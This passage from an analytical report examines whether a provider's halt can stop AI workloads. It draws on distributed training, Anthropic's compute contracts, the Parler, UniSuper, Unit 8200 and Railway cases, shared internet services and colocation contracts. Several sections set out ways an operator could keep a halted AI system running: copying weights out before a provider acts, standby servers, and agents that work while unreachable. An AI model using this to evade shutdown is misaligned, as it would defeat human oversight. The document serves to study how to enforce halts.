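Researchers are trying to remove this constraint. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets each site train alone for hundreds of steps before the sites merge their results. With 500 steps of ten seconds each, the sites merge about every 83 minutes, so a 27-minute transfer becomes tolerable. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (Douillard et al., 2025) describes sending the updates in pieces while training continues. It reports similar quality on models with billions of parameters, with about a hundredth of the bandwidth.

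Some groups have trained this way over the ordinary internet. In May 2025 the start-up Prime Intellect released INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model it had improved through reinforcement learning on machines around the world. Reinforcement learning suits distant sites because much of the computing goes into generating attempts at problems, which can be divided among sites just as serving can. In 2026 the Covenant-72B project reported training a 72-billion-parameter model from scratch on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text).

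That is impressive, but far from the frontier. Training Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, a frontier model from 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶, or about a thousand times more.

The largest companies do train models across distant sites, but the sites tend to belong to one owner. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had linked its new AI data centres in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fibre so that they could work on the same job. Microsoft could end such a run at both sites, even though a fire in Atlanta would not. For now, a halt by one provider is therefore much more effective against a frontier training run than against a finished model.

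### How AI developers spread their computing

Frontier model developers are among the customers best placed to survive the loss of a provider. Anthropic says that it trains and runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and that this gives customers greater resilience. It calls Amazon its primary cloud provider but sells Claude through all three hyperscalers. OpenAI also buys computing from more than one provider. In late October 2025 it committed to buy another $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, and a few days later it announced a $38 billion deal with AWS.

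Anthropic's contracts are unusually well documented, because the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) lists the main ones:

| Supplier | Hardware | Amount | Term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google TPUs, leased as equipment | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, more capacity from 2027 |
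| SpaceXAI | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 |
| Google | TPUs | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 |
| Amazon | Trainium among others | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 |
| Microsoft | Nvidia GPUs | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia GPUs | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia GPUs | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 |

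Anthropic also expects to spend $125–150 billion on more TPU capacity between 2028 and 2031. Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that an amended filing raised the Google minimum to $121.3 billion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* puts the total at $895.4 billion through 2045, across dozens of contracts that the company largely can't back out of.

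No single supplier accounts for much more than a fifth of the listed total, but the three TPU entries make up slightly over half of it. A fault in Google's chips or their software could therefore hurt Anthropic far more than a dispute with any one company. The contract values also don't show who could physically switch off the TPUs that Anthropic leases from Broadcom.

A large part of this capacity doesn't exist yet. Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026) says the Amazon deal covers up to five gigawatts, while The Indian Express reports that Anthropic expected to have a little over 3.5 gigawatts from all its suppliers combined in 2026. An analyst in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* thinks Anthropic's spread of suppliers gives it more room for error than a smaller lab has, but warns that contracted capacity is different from capacity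 with power and permits. Only machines that are already running can help restore the workload in the first days after a halt.

Anthropic also has no obvious spare computing capacity. It told investors that demand has consistently exceeded its computing power, and that the short-term capacity it buys when it urgently needs more usually costs more per unit. One of its largest contracts, with SpaceXAI, is also among the easier ones to lose, since either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial periods end in early 2027.

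But Anthropic could also draw on computing it uses for other work, because it runs all its computing as a single pool. By Tom's Hardware's calculation, no more than 27% of what the company spent on computing in the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Most of the rest went on training, research and internal use. If a provider with half of Anthropic's machines cut it off, the company could in principle pause its research and keep serving all its customers from the other half. However, the remaining chips might be the wrong type or in the wrong place, and customers need more than the average at peak hours. Even so, a halt aimed at a model already in use could end up stopping mostly research.

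## Did customers recover after one provider cut them off?

Outsiders rarely learn how a customer recovered after losing a provider, but three cases are among the better documented. Amazon suspended Parler, an American social network, in 2021, and the site partly returned after five weeks. Google accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund, in 2024, and the fund recovered in less than two weeks. Microsoft cut off some of its services to Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, in 2025, but the unit had reportedly moved its data before then.

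### Parler's search for a host

Some of the Donald Trump supporters who stormed the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 had used Parler to plan and cheer on the attack. By Saturday 9 January, Apple and Google had removed Parler's app from their stores. Amazon then told Parler that AWS would stop hosting it at midnight on Sunday. In its letter, quoted in Computer Weekly's *Cut off from the cloud* (2021), Amazon cited 98 posts that appeared to incite violence and dismissed Parler's plan to moderate with volunteers.

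Parler sued the next day, claiming that Amazon owed it 30 days' notice. Amazon replied that it had raised its concerns over several weeks. Parler had little more than a day's firm warning that it would be cut off.

Parler's chief executive, John Matze, told users to expect up to a week offline. He said the company had prepared for this by "never relying on Amazon's proprietary infrastructure". Its software should therefore have run on ordinary rented servers anywhere, without the rewriting that slows most moves between clouds. He also claimed that many providers were competing for the business.

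Matze soon revised his estimate. He said the software and everyone's data were ready to go, but that most companies with enough servers had "shut their doors to us". Parler's text message and email providers had dropped it too, and so had its lawyers. Six other web hosts turned Parler down, according to KPBS's *Why SkySilk Came Out of Nowhere To Save Parler After Capitol Riot*.

SkySilk, a little-known Los Angeles host with fewer than 50 employees, eventually accepted Parler. Former staff described a chaotic company whose managers had told them to aim for a tiny fraction of Amazon's business. Its chief executive, Kevin Matossian, said he took Parler on because he found the unchecked power of big technology companies as frightening as the hate on some websites, though he admitted that the attention wouldn't hurt SkySilk. Once the well-known hosts had refused, an unknown one could become known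 by accepting, so a halt that depends only on hosts' concern for their reputations may not last.

Parler returned on 15 February, 36 days after the suspension. The site worked only intermittently that day, and its app was still missing from both stores, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Parler back online after getting boot from Amazon over riot*. Users' older posts were gone, even though Matze had said in January that Parler had the data. SkySilk may not have had the capacity to serve them, or Parler may have preferred to start over. In March, only people who had opened accounts before 10 January could use the site.

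Corey Quinn, a consultant on Amazon's cloud, had predicted something like this in January, when he told Computer Weekly that Parler could put up a sign-up page within a week but that restoring the full service with its history would be "a very heavy lift". He thought Parler might be able to run on its own machines by June if it rushed. Another analyst, Nick McQuire, expected that to take months, if not years. Quinn also warned that an angry stranger could easily knock a customer on an obscure host offline by paying $100 to flood the site with traffic.

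Amazon's halt disrupted Parler fairly effectively. The service, which had an audience of more than 12 million, was offline for five weeks and came back damaged. But Amazon got little of what it had asked for. Parler's new rules expressly banned only posts that broke the law, and the company promised to remove as little as possible. By then it had also dismissed Matze, who claimed that he lost his job for proposing a stricter policy.

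Nobody ordered the other hosts to refuse Parler. Each company had probably watched the same riot on television and wanted nothing to do with Parler, which is a simpler explanation than Matze's claim of a coordinated attack by Amazon, Google and Apple. The refusals had nearly the same effect as a coordinated halt until one small company agreed to host Parler.

### UniSuper's deleted cloud

UniSuper, a fund that invested A$135 billion for more than 647,000 members, was cut off by a provider that wanted it back. The fund had replaced its two data centres in Melbourne with Google's VMware service. Customers of that service rent a "private cloud", a reserved group of machines that run VMware's software for managing virtual machines.

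Google staff set up one of these private clouds in early 2023 with an internal tool and left a field blank. The tool filled in a default term of one year, and Google's system deleted the private cloud when the term ended. UniSuper received no warning because the system notified customers only about deletions they had requested, according to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024).

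The deletion also removed UniSuper's spare copy. In a joint statement with Google on 8 May, UniSuper (2024) said it had duplicates in "two geographies" and that the deletion of its subscription had removed both. Google Cloud later specified two zones, which are separate groups of data centres within a single region, not the distant regions that "geographies" suggests. UniSuper now refers readers of its statement to Google's account for clarification. In either version, both copies depended on the same subscription.

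The two companies also described the backups differently. UniSuper said its backups with another provider had limited data loss and made the restoration much easier. Google Cloud said that backups in its own storage service had survived in the same region and, along with third-party backup software, were "instrumental" in the restoration. TechSpot noted that this conflicted with earlier indications from UniSuper that its backups at Google had been lost too.

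Both sets of backups probably contributed, but the disagreement matters for judging how much the outside copies achieved. If UniSuper rebuilt mainly from the other provider's backups, the case is good evidence that a copy beyond the first provider's reach can restore hundreds of virtual machines. The evidence is weaker if UniSuper relied mostly on backups in Google's own storage, because a deliberate suspension would normally have cut off access to that storage too.

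Compton's *What went wrong with UniSuper and Google Cloud?* dates the outage from 2 to 13 May. About a week in, iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reported that UniSuper expected to restore some online member services that day. Members went without those services for nine days, according to iTnews' *UniSuper's Google cloud deletion traced to "blank parameter" in setup*. Engineers from both companies worked around the clock to recreate the private cloud, restore its network and security settings, reinstall the applications and recover the data.

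UniSuper took nine days to restore its online services, even though it had almost every advantage except a warning. Google had made an embarrassing mistake and badly wanted to fix it. The fund's Google account, its other private clouds and its projects were intact, so it didn't need to find a new host, open an account or persuade anyone to raise a quota. If Google had deliberately suspended the whole account and refused to help, recovery would almost certainly have taken longer, though UniSuper might have avoided some of the rewriting by moving to another provider that runs VMware's software.

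The case therefore strongly supports keeping backups outside the main provider, but it offers little evidence about whether a customer can resume its workload elsewhere when the provider wants to keep it stopped.

### Unit 8200 moves its data first

Unit 8200 is the Israeli army's signals intelligence unit, roughly comparable to America's National Security Agency. Its commander met Microsoft's chief executive in late 2021 to discuss moving intelligence data to the cloud, and engineers from both organizations then built the unit a separate area within Azure. The army's own servers couldn't hold all the unit's recordings of Palestinians' phone calls, so the unit stored them in Azure, mostly in data centers in the Netherlands. +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians* quotes the project's goal as "a million calls an hour".

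The magazine published its investigation with the Guardian and the Israeli outlet Local Call on 6 August 2025. Microsoft announced a review on 15 August. On 25 September, Microsoft president Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled "specified" subscriptions belonging to Israel's defence ministry, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft had told Israeli officials about its findings the week before, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF blocked from some Microsoft services after storing surveillance data*.

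Datamation's *Microsoft Blocks Israeli Military Access to AI and Cloud* (2025), following the Guardian, reported that the recordings left Microsoft's servers within days of the August investigation. Unit 8200 had about seven weeks between the first public sign of trouble and the halt, and if the report is right, it moved the recordings in the first week.

Microsoft was slow partly because it was careful. Smith said the company had not looked at the customer's content, to protect the customer's privacy, and had relied on Microsoft's own financial records, documents and messages. He thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't access. During the Parler affair, Quinn similarly said that Amazon learns about abuse mainly from complaints. A provider that can't see inside a workload has to investigate before it can justify a halt, and a public investigation warns the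 customer.

#### How much data, and where did it go?

Some outlets reported that the archive held 8 terabytes, while Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says* cites the Guardian for a figure of up to 8,000. The larger figure fits much better with the original investigation. According to +972 Magazine, leaked documents showed 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data on Microsoft's Dutch servers in July 2025, or about 200 million hours of audio. The reporters couldn't tell how much of that belonged to Unit 8200.

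At the same number of hours per terabyte, 8 terabytes would hold about 140,000 hours of audio. A million one-minute calls add up to almost 17,000 hours, so a system that recorded that many every hour would fill 8 terabytes in a little over eight hours. The figure was presumably meant to be 8,000 terabytes.

But even at 100 gigabits a second, moving 8,000 terabytes would take just over a week, not a few days. The unit may have had faster connections, started earlier, or moved only part of the archive. The reports rest on anonymous sources and don't explain how the transfer worked, so the exact size and speed are uncertain, though it's reasonable to believe that the data left quickly.

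Where the data went is even less certain. The Guardian's sources said Unit 8200 planned to move it to Amazon. Ynetnews wrote that the data "may now be shifting" there, while JNS wrote that the unit had reportedly moved it. Neither Amazon nor the army answered reporters' questions. In June 2026, The Decoder still described the transfer only as planned.

Newer leaks show that Amazon holds Israeli military data. IBTimes UK's *Israeli Military Uploaded 3.5 Million Photos of Palestinians to Amazon* reports that a different army department uploaded 3.5 million photographs of Palestinians to an Amazon data centre near Tel Aviv in early 2024. This makes a move to Amazon more plausible but doesn't confirm it, because the upload happened more than a year before Microsoft's halt and involved other records. The army has also denied that Microsoft ever stored or processed its data, which is hard to reconcile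 with Smith's finding that the defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands.

Amazon would have been an obvious choice for Unit 8200. Amazon and Google had beaten Microsoft to Israel's main government cloud contract, called Nimbus, according to Globes' *Microsoft blocks IDF Unit 8200 from using Azure*. The contract forbids Amazon from restricting or suspending the Israeli military's use of its services, even if Israel breaks Amazon's terms, according to La Notizia's *Riconoscimento facciale a Gaza, la rivelazione del Guardian*. If that report is right, Unit 8200 could move from Microsoft, which had just investigated it, to Amazon, which had promised not to cut it off.

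Years earlier, in 2022, an Israeli justice ministry opinion, which +972 Magazine quotes, warned that human-rights laws in Europe might lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Governments can negotiate a promise like the one in the Nimbus contract, and perhaps a very large AI developer could too, but few other businesses could.

#### What the unit lost

Unit 8200 moved the recordings but, according to Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services*, lost Microsoft's large-scale processing and its AI tools for analysing the calls. The newspaper reported that switching to another provider would take time and technical effort. Analysts expected a temporary drop in efficiency, but not paralysis.

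Nobody outside has established whether there was a drop, or how long it lasted. The unit could also fall back on its own servers, where it had previously stored the calls of tens of thousands of suspects. Microsoft kept supplying the army with other services, including cybersecurity, so its action was narrow as well as late. It may have disrupted the analysis for a while, but it probably didn't deprive the unit of its data.

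### Comparing the cases

| | Parler | UniSuper | Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut off | 10 January 2021 | 2 May 2024 | 25 September 2025 |
| Warning | About a day, after weeks of complaints | None | About seven weeks from the first press reports |
| Held elsewhere | Software and data, by its own account | Backups with another provider | Most or all of the recordings, reportedly |
| Size | Not published | Hundreds of virtual machines | Up to 8,000 terabytes, reportedly |
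| Other hosts | Six refused, one accepted | Not needed | Amazon, reportedly planned |
| Return | Partial after 36 days | Online services after 9 days, full service after about 11 | Unknown |

The willingness of hosts seems to have mattered most, since good preparation shortens a move only once a company has agreed to be the new host. By Matze's account Parler was very well prepared, with portable software and its data in hand, yet it took four times as long to return in part as UniSuper took to restore its online services. Parler first had to find a willing host, which UniSuper already had. The two workloads were so different that the comparison is imperfect, but Matze himself blamed the refusals rather than the software.

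Unit 8200's case suggests that a customer with enough warning can move even a lot of data quickly. The unit had by far the largest known body of data and reportedly moved it the fastest, because it started while Microsoft was still hosting the data. The weights of even a very large AI model are thousands of times smaller, so a developer that feared a halt could copy them out long before its provider finished a review. A provider that wanted to prevent this would have to act before announcing anything, which would leave it less time to make sure it was right.

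All three customers had copies outside their provider, and these helped each of them recover. The cases can't show how much the copies helped, because there is no customer without them for comparison. Such a customer might never have recovered.

There are few newer cases. The 2026 suspension of Railway, a hosting company, mainly shows how a halt at one provider affects machines on others. In July 2025, Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner part-owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union imposed sanctions on it. Nayara moved its email to an Indian company, Rediff, and sued Microsoft in Delhi. Microsoft restored the services about a week after cutting them off. A customer can therefore try to recover by asking a sympathetic court to make the original provider restore service, and a halt that follows one jurisdiction's rules may not last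 in another.

These cases are too few to give a typical recovery time, and they are a biased sample. If a company switches to a standby within a minute, its users may never notice and no reporter will write about it. A small firm that loses its account and closes may also go unreported. Most of the facts also come from people with a stake in the story. Matze was reassuring his users and fighting Amazon, Google was defending its reputation, and the claims about Unit 8200's transfer come from unnamed sources.

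None of these customers is known to have had a full second copy running elsewhere when its provider cut it off, so the cases don't test active-active arrangements. None had to replace a large cluster of accelerators, either. Parler needed only ordinary servers, and SkySilk, a company with fewer than 50 employees, could supply enough of them. The operator of a small AI model might find a similar host just as easily. A developer that needed thousands of GPUs would have far fewer hosts to ask, and a handful of refusals could keep it offline for much longer than five weeks.

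## When does one provider's halt stop machines on other clouds?

Parler, UniSuper and Unit 8200 each lost access to what they kept at the provider that cut them off, but that provider could not affect their copies elsewhere. But a suspension by one provider can also cut off software running on other machines. In May 2026 Google Cloud mistakenly suspended the hosting company Railway, and within an hour people could no longer reach software that Railway was running on Amazon's machines and on its own.

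Railway runs programmers' code for them. It had 3 million users at the time, according to InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account, Causing Eight-Hour Platform-Wide Outage* (2026). Railway started on Google's cloud and in March 2025 finished moving its customers' workloads to its own servers, which it calls Metal. But it left its main database and its API, which customers' tools use to send it instructions, at Google. The Stack quotes the company as saying this was "well within our risk model".

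In early 2026, demand outgrew Railway's own servers, and the company began renting machines from Google and Amazon again. By June, 40% of its workloads ran on rented machines, as Imbriaco reported in *The next generation of Metal; Railway Metal Gen 2*.

### How the suspension spread

When somebody opens an application hosted on Railway, the request first reaches a router at the edge of Railway's network. The router uses a list of routes to find the machine running the application and forwards the request there. The list comes from Railway's network control plane, which in May 2026 ran only at Google. Each router stored a copy of the list for a limited time, so it could keep forwarding requests during a short interruption.

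On 19 May an automated action by Google suspended many accounts, including Railway's. Everything Railway ran at Google stopped at once. Applications on Amazon's machines and on Metal kept serving users until the routers' stored routes expired. The routers could not get new ones, so they returned "not found" errors even though the applications were still running. At the worst point, users could not reach any Railway workload in any region.

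Khanduri and De Arkland (2026), in *Incident Report*, published Railway's timeline. These are its main events:

| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22:10 | Railway's monitoring detects failures in its API |
| 22:19 | Staff discover that Google has suspended the account |
| 22:29 | Google restores access to the account, but the machines are off and the disks inaccessible |
| 22:35 | Stored routes begin to expire, and applications on Amazon and Metal become unreachable |
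| 23:54 | All the disks at Google are ready |
| 01:30 | Machines at Google begin to recover |
| 01:38 | Railway's routers serve traffic again |
| 03:59 | Customers' new deployments begin to go through |
| 06:14 | Railway has restored service and continues to monitor it |

Google reopened Railway's account six minutes before the first applications on other clouds failed. The suspension lasted at most 19 minutes, but it made those applications unreachable for about three hours, and Railway took about eight hours to restore everything.

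A provider that halts a workload by mistake can't count on undoing the damage by lifting the halt. Reopening Railway's account didn't restart anything. The disks, machines and network each had to recover separately, and the network delayed the rest. Khanduri and De Arkland were still waiting to hear whether Google had caused that delay. Railway then released its backlog of deployments gradually to avoid overloading its systems. Meanwhile GitHub, which stores many customers' code and handles some of their logins, was receiving so many requests from Railway at once that it began limiting them. This blocked some logins and builds, which turn code into runnable programs.

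The times aren't entirely consistent. In their text, Khanduri and De Arkland say the suspension happened at 22:20, ten minutes after their monitoring detected its effects. They also say the network ran for an hour before the routes expired, but the timeline suggests 15 to 25 minutes. Different routers may have stored their routes at different times, which would explain some of the gap.

Railway had some warning of this weakness. In April 2025, maintenance on a database at Google cut all connections to the network control plane. Railway lost some routes, and Asia was affected most, according to Chen's *Incident Report* of that month. Chen traced the problem to having one control plane for the whole world instead of one per region.

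Another failure, in October 2025, was much milder. According to Chen's *Incident Report* from that month, a database change took down Railway's API and dashboard, but every running application stayed online. Customers couldn't release new code that day, but those who didn't try would have noticed nothing. How far a halt spreads therefore depends on whether running software needs the missing part continuously or only when somebody changes something.

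### Did Railway remove the dependency?

For about three hours, Google's halt affected machines that Google neither owned nor controlled. Amazon hadn't agreed to stop anything, and Railway was trying hard to keep its service up. Many of the affected customers had no contract with Google for the software that went offline.

Some Railway customers may not have known whose machines they were on. Cherepanov, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2026), in *We stopped a Railway migration 3 weeks out*, describe loading the same copy of a database onto two Railway services in the same week. The load took 382 minutes on one of Railway's older servers and 71 minutes on a machine rented from Google. They abandoned the move partly because they couldn't predict which hardware they would get. A workload in that position can move onto or off machines that Google can halt directly, without the customer doing anything.

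A single call from a government to Google could take a Railway workload offline on three sets of machines, but it would take every other Railway customer offline too. It would also work only while Railway depended on Google, and Railway began removing that dependency immediately.

Its founder, Jake Cooper, explained what went wrong the next day in *We designed the network control plane to survive AZ failures without interruption* (2026). The company had planned for the loss of individual data centres, but losing a whole cloud "was not in our threat model". His solution was to run part of the control plane on Google, on Amazon and on Metal, so that the others could supply routes if one was lost.

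Railway also planned to spread its database across Google, Amazon and Metal. Such a database keeps working as long as a majority of its copies can communicate with each other. If Railway kept two copies at Google, two at Amazon and one on Metal, it could lose any one of the three and still have at least three of the five copies. With all five at Google, a suspension would leave it with none. The third planned change was to use Google only as a backup for the systems that carry customers' traffic.

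Railway appears to have completed the routing repair within about six weeks. In *Where Railway is, and where it's going (Summer 2026)*, Saraceno (2026) writes that the company has finished switching to a "fully distributed network router", which can send traffic over backup links when one cloud fails. He doesn't mention the database, so it's unclear whether Railway finished that part. He says Railway has been running drills on every single point of failure it could identify, but he gives no results. Railway had also tested its old control plane against the loss of machines and components, and those tests missed the problem that brought it down.

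If the repair works, a second suspension would still stop the workloads on Google's machines, but the rest should remain reachable. Google and Amazon together hosted 40% of Railway's workloads in June, so Google would be able to disrupt less than 40% of them, down from all of them.

Other companies would probably react the same way. An outage shows engineers which dependency they overlooked, and customers press them to fix it. One business customer quoted by InfoQ had already made an "emergency migration" to Microsoft's Azure by the next day. A provider's ability to stop machines on other clouds is therefore most useful the first time, against an operator that doesn't know about the dependency.

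### Other services that clouds share

Railway built its own dependency on Google, but most workloads also rely on outside companies that serve customers on every cloud. Any of these companies could withdraw its service.

| Service | Who runs it | When a withdrawal takes effect | How easily the customer can replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain name | A registry, such as Verisign for .com, and the registrar that sells the name | Within minutes to about two days, as stored answers expire | A new name takes minutes, but users have to find it |
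| Login service | Okta, Microsoft, Google and others | New logins fail at once, while people already logged in may have hours or days | Slowly, because accounts and permissions have to move |
| Certificate | Certificate authorities, such as Let's Encrypt | Usually at the next renewal, often weeks away; cancellation can act sooner, but browsers check for it unevenly | Another authority can often issue one in minutes |
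| Container registry | Docker, GitHub and the hyperscalers | When a new machine needs to download the software | Easily with a copy elsewhere, otherwise by rebuilding from source code |
| Code host | GitHub, GitLab and others | At the next release | The code is easy to move because programmers usually have copies, but automated build steps take longer |
| Content-delivery network | Cloudflare, Fastly, Akamai and others | Within minutes | Often within hours, unless the site relies on the network's security features |
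| Payment processor | Stripe, Adyen and others | New sales stop at once, but the software runs until the money does | In days or weeks, because a new processor has to approve the business |

A content-delivery network keeps copies of a site's pages and images near its users, and often filters out attacks.

Domain names may have the widest reach of these services. On 3 July 2026 the Albanian authority that runs the .al registry tried to replace the key it uses to sign its directory entries. ilert's *AKEP* (2026) explains that the authority stopped publishing the old key while the internet's central directory still pointed to it. Systems that check these signatures had to reject the answers. Stored answers delayed the failure, much as at Railway, but as they expired, .al sites became unreachable for users of those systems, wherever the sites were hosted. Systems that didn't check signatures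 would have been unaffected, and a site with a second name under .com would still have worked under that name.

Cancelling a program's credentials is faster than suspending a whole hosting company, and it leaves other customers alone. Programs that use Google's services often log in through a service account, an identity for software rather than a person. A program running on Amazon might use one to read files stored at Google. Disabling the account can cut off access immediately and interrupts every workload that uses it, according to EconoTimes' *Railway Issues Guidance for Potentially Exposed Google Cloud Keys* (2026). But a program that keeps its files at Amazon and never contacts Google would be unaffected.

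Railway issued that guidance after attackers broke into its systems in October 2026. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how they decrypted stored settings, which can include passwords and keys, from up to 100,000 of its customers' workspaces, apparently to find credentials for AI services. In response, Railway twice stopped all builds and cancelled every login session. Builds were working again for everyone about two days after the first stop. Stopping builds prevents customers from releasing new code, but it doesn't by itself stop software that is already running.

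Suspending a company can also affect customers whose accounts it works on. SSLMate, which manages certificates, uses identities in its own Google account to log in to its customers' Google accounts. Google has suspended SSLMate's access repeatedly since 2024, according to agwa.name. Each time, SSLMate presumably lost its connection to customers Google had no complaint against, and they might not have noticed until a certificate needed renewing.

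Some shared services are easy to replace because customers already buy them from several companies. In May 2026 Railway fixed a slowdown by dropping a faulty content-delivery network, in an incident that lasted 31 minutes, according to IsDown's *Elevated latency in US East edge network* (2026). In February, during a wave of attacks and a Cloudflare outage, Railway had brought in Fastly as an emergency measure (Saraceno and Walton, *Incident Report*, 2026). Fastly was willing to help, but a customer that several networks had refused on principle would have been in Parler's position.

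Control over payments may matter more as AI systems start to buy their own computing. Saraceno writes that Railway has adopted a protocol from Stripe through which an AI agent can open an account, pay and start a working system "in one continuous loop". An agent that relied on this protocol would need Stripe's cooperation for each new account, so Stripe could block the agent at every host that uses the protocol, though not at hosts that accept payment some other way.

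### Outages that crossed from one cloud to another

Accidental outages give some idea of how much these services share. On 12 June 2025, Google made a faulty change to the system that checks requests to its cloud, and services failed around the world. GitLab's *Incident Review* lists storage, virtual machines, domain names and permissions among the affected services. GitLab runs on Google but hosts code for customers on every cloud, and the failure disrupted its container registry and the machines that build customers' software. Most of GitLab's services had recovered by 20:47, and it closed the incident about two hours later. A customer whose application ran at Amazon could have had trouble releasing a new version during the outage, but the existing version would have kept running.

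The same outage hit Cloudflare harder, because one of its central data stores relied partly on Google. Cloudflare reported that about 90% of requests to that store failed during an outage of almost two and a half hours. Its Access product, which checks employees' identities before letting them into company applications, rejected every new identity-based login. Employees who weren't already logged in couldn't reach those applications, even though the applications were still working, whether at Amazon, at Microsoft or in the company's own building. Cloudflare then began removing the store's dependence on a single outside provider, as Railway would a year later.

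Long lists of brands that go offline together can exaggerate how far a failure spreads between clouds. When Amazon's cloud failed in October 2025, it took down parts of Heroku, a hosting company similar to Railway (Heroku, 2025). But Heroku runs its customers' applications on Amazon's machines, so the failure reached another company without reaching another cloud.

### Unreachable software may still be running

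On the night of the Railway suspension, a website on one of Railway's Amazon machines would have been idle once the routes expired, because no requests were arriving. A batch job with its data already on the machine's disk could have finished on time, and its owner would only have had to wait to collect the results.

An AI agent might also have kept running. A typical agent asks a model what to do next, does it, and sends the result back to the model. The agent opens these connections itself, so it can work without receiving requests from outside. The routers that failed at Railway handled incoming requests. Khanduri and De Arkland don't say whether outgoing connections still worked, but if they did, an agent whose model and files were outside Google could have continued for the whole three hours. Removing its domain name would have made no difference either. To interrupt it, someone would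 have had to withdraw something it used at every step, such as access to the model.

Cutting the connections between machines does more to stop computation than cutting off users. In July 2026 one of Railway's network carriers developed a fault, and Railway moved its traffic to other carriers within about 50 minutes. Railway then disconnected a second carrier and accidentally left one site without a stable route to the internet for about 20 minutes. At the peak, about 20,000 private links between servers failed, according to Chen's *Incident Report* of July 2026. In such a failure, an application that kept its database on another server could stall even if its own machine was healthy, and a training run spread over many servers would stall almost immediately.

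The May suspension also prevented customers from stopping their own software through Railway. Its dashboard and API were offline, so customers couldn't log in or, according to InfoQ, retrieve their database backups. If a customer had noticed at 23:00 that an agent on one of the Amazon machines was deleting files in another company's system, they would have had to cancel the agent's credentials elsewhere or reach someone at Railway with direct access to the machine.

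So for several hours, Railway customers couldn't start new copies of their software or shut down the ones still running on other clouds. If the operator is cooperating, it would be safer to shut down every copy through the control plane before anyone suspends the account that hosts it.

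## Who can stop the part that runs on a customer's own machines?

Suppose the small company behind chat.example.com still runs its main copy at provider A, but now keeps a standby on a server it owns, which has two GPUs and sits in a locked cage in a colocation building. The company keeps its monitoring program and DNS records outside A, so if A suspends the account, users reach the standby within minutes.

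A's halt leaves the server in the cage running, along with its connection to the internet. The company's staff could finish the halt in about a minute by shutting the server down remotely. If they refuse, somebody else has to take away something the server needs:

| Layer | Who can cut it | What that party would normally need |
|---|---|---|
| Machines | The company that owns them | Only its own decision |
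| Building | The colocation operator, which can lock the company out | A breach of contract and usually notice, or a court order |
| Power | The operator for one cage, or the electricity supplier for the whole building | For the operator, the same as above; for the supplier, unpaid bills, a physical danger or an official order |
| Network | Each carrier for its own line, or the operator for the cables between the cage and the carriers | A breach of contract, or a court order |
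| Software licences | The software's vendor | Usually a licence that is due for renewal |

The last row doesn't help here, because the server runs Linux and other open-source software that needs no renewal. If the company won't stop the server, the colocation operator is best placed to do it, since it controls the cage's power, cables and door.

### What a colocation contract allows

A colocation customer typically gets a licence to use space and power, as in Centersquare's *Master Services Agreement* (2024). Equinix, one of the largest operators, has a similar contract for US federal customers. If the customer breaks an important term, Equinix must give written notice and 30 days to fix the problem (10 days if the customer hasn't paid) before it can end the order.

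A faster procedure applies to safety threats and to equipment that interferes mechanically or electrically with the building or other customers. The customer has one hour to stop the problem, offer an acceptable plan or let Equinix's staff deal with it. After that, Equinix can suspend service. The clause probably covers only physical hazards, since the contract gives fire as its example, though a lawyer might argue that a dangerous AI system is also a threat to safety.

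Some operators have more freedom to act. A Cologix contract in Law Insider, an online library of contracts, also gives customers 30 days, unless Cologix alone judges that they might interfere with other customers or pose a serious operational risk. The data-centre company QTS can suspend service immediately if a customer refuses to stop using internet access bought from QTS for illegal or objectionable purposes, according to Law Insider's *Common use of Internet Access Services Clause in Contracts*. A customer can avoid that clause by buying its internet access elsewhere.

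A law against running the model might not speed up a shutdown much. Equinix requires customers to have the legal right to operate their equipment, so a ban would put a customer running the model in breach, but the breach might only start the 30-day period. A court order addressed to the operator would be faster.

Ending the contract is also a poor way to make a halt last, because the company would have ten days to remove its server and could then restart it elsewhere. The clause in Equinix's contract about customers who don't pay is a better model. It lets Equinix suspend service, deny the customer entry, and stop it from removing equipment until the bill is settled. A halt to an AI workload would be more likely to last if the order likewise kept the power off and the cage locked.

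The server should stop as soon as the operator cuts the power. Switch, which runs large data centres in the US, doesn't allow customers to install their own backup batteries behind its power system.

But the operator may not know that it should act. Cologix's *Policies and Procedures* (2023) describes an online portal that covers power use, cable orders, deliveries and permission to enter, none of which reveals what the machines are computing. If the company's server draws 500 watts while idle and 1,500 after it takes over from A, the operator can see power use triple, but a weather simulation would look the same. Equinix forbids customers from subletting their space without permission, though a customer could presumably rent out time on its machines.

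### Sites the customer owns

If the company moves the server into an office it owns, no colocation operator is involved. The parties that could still intervene are the company itself, the network carriers, the electricity supplier and the courts.

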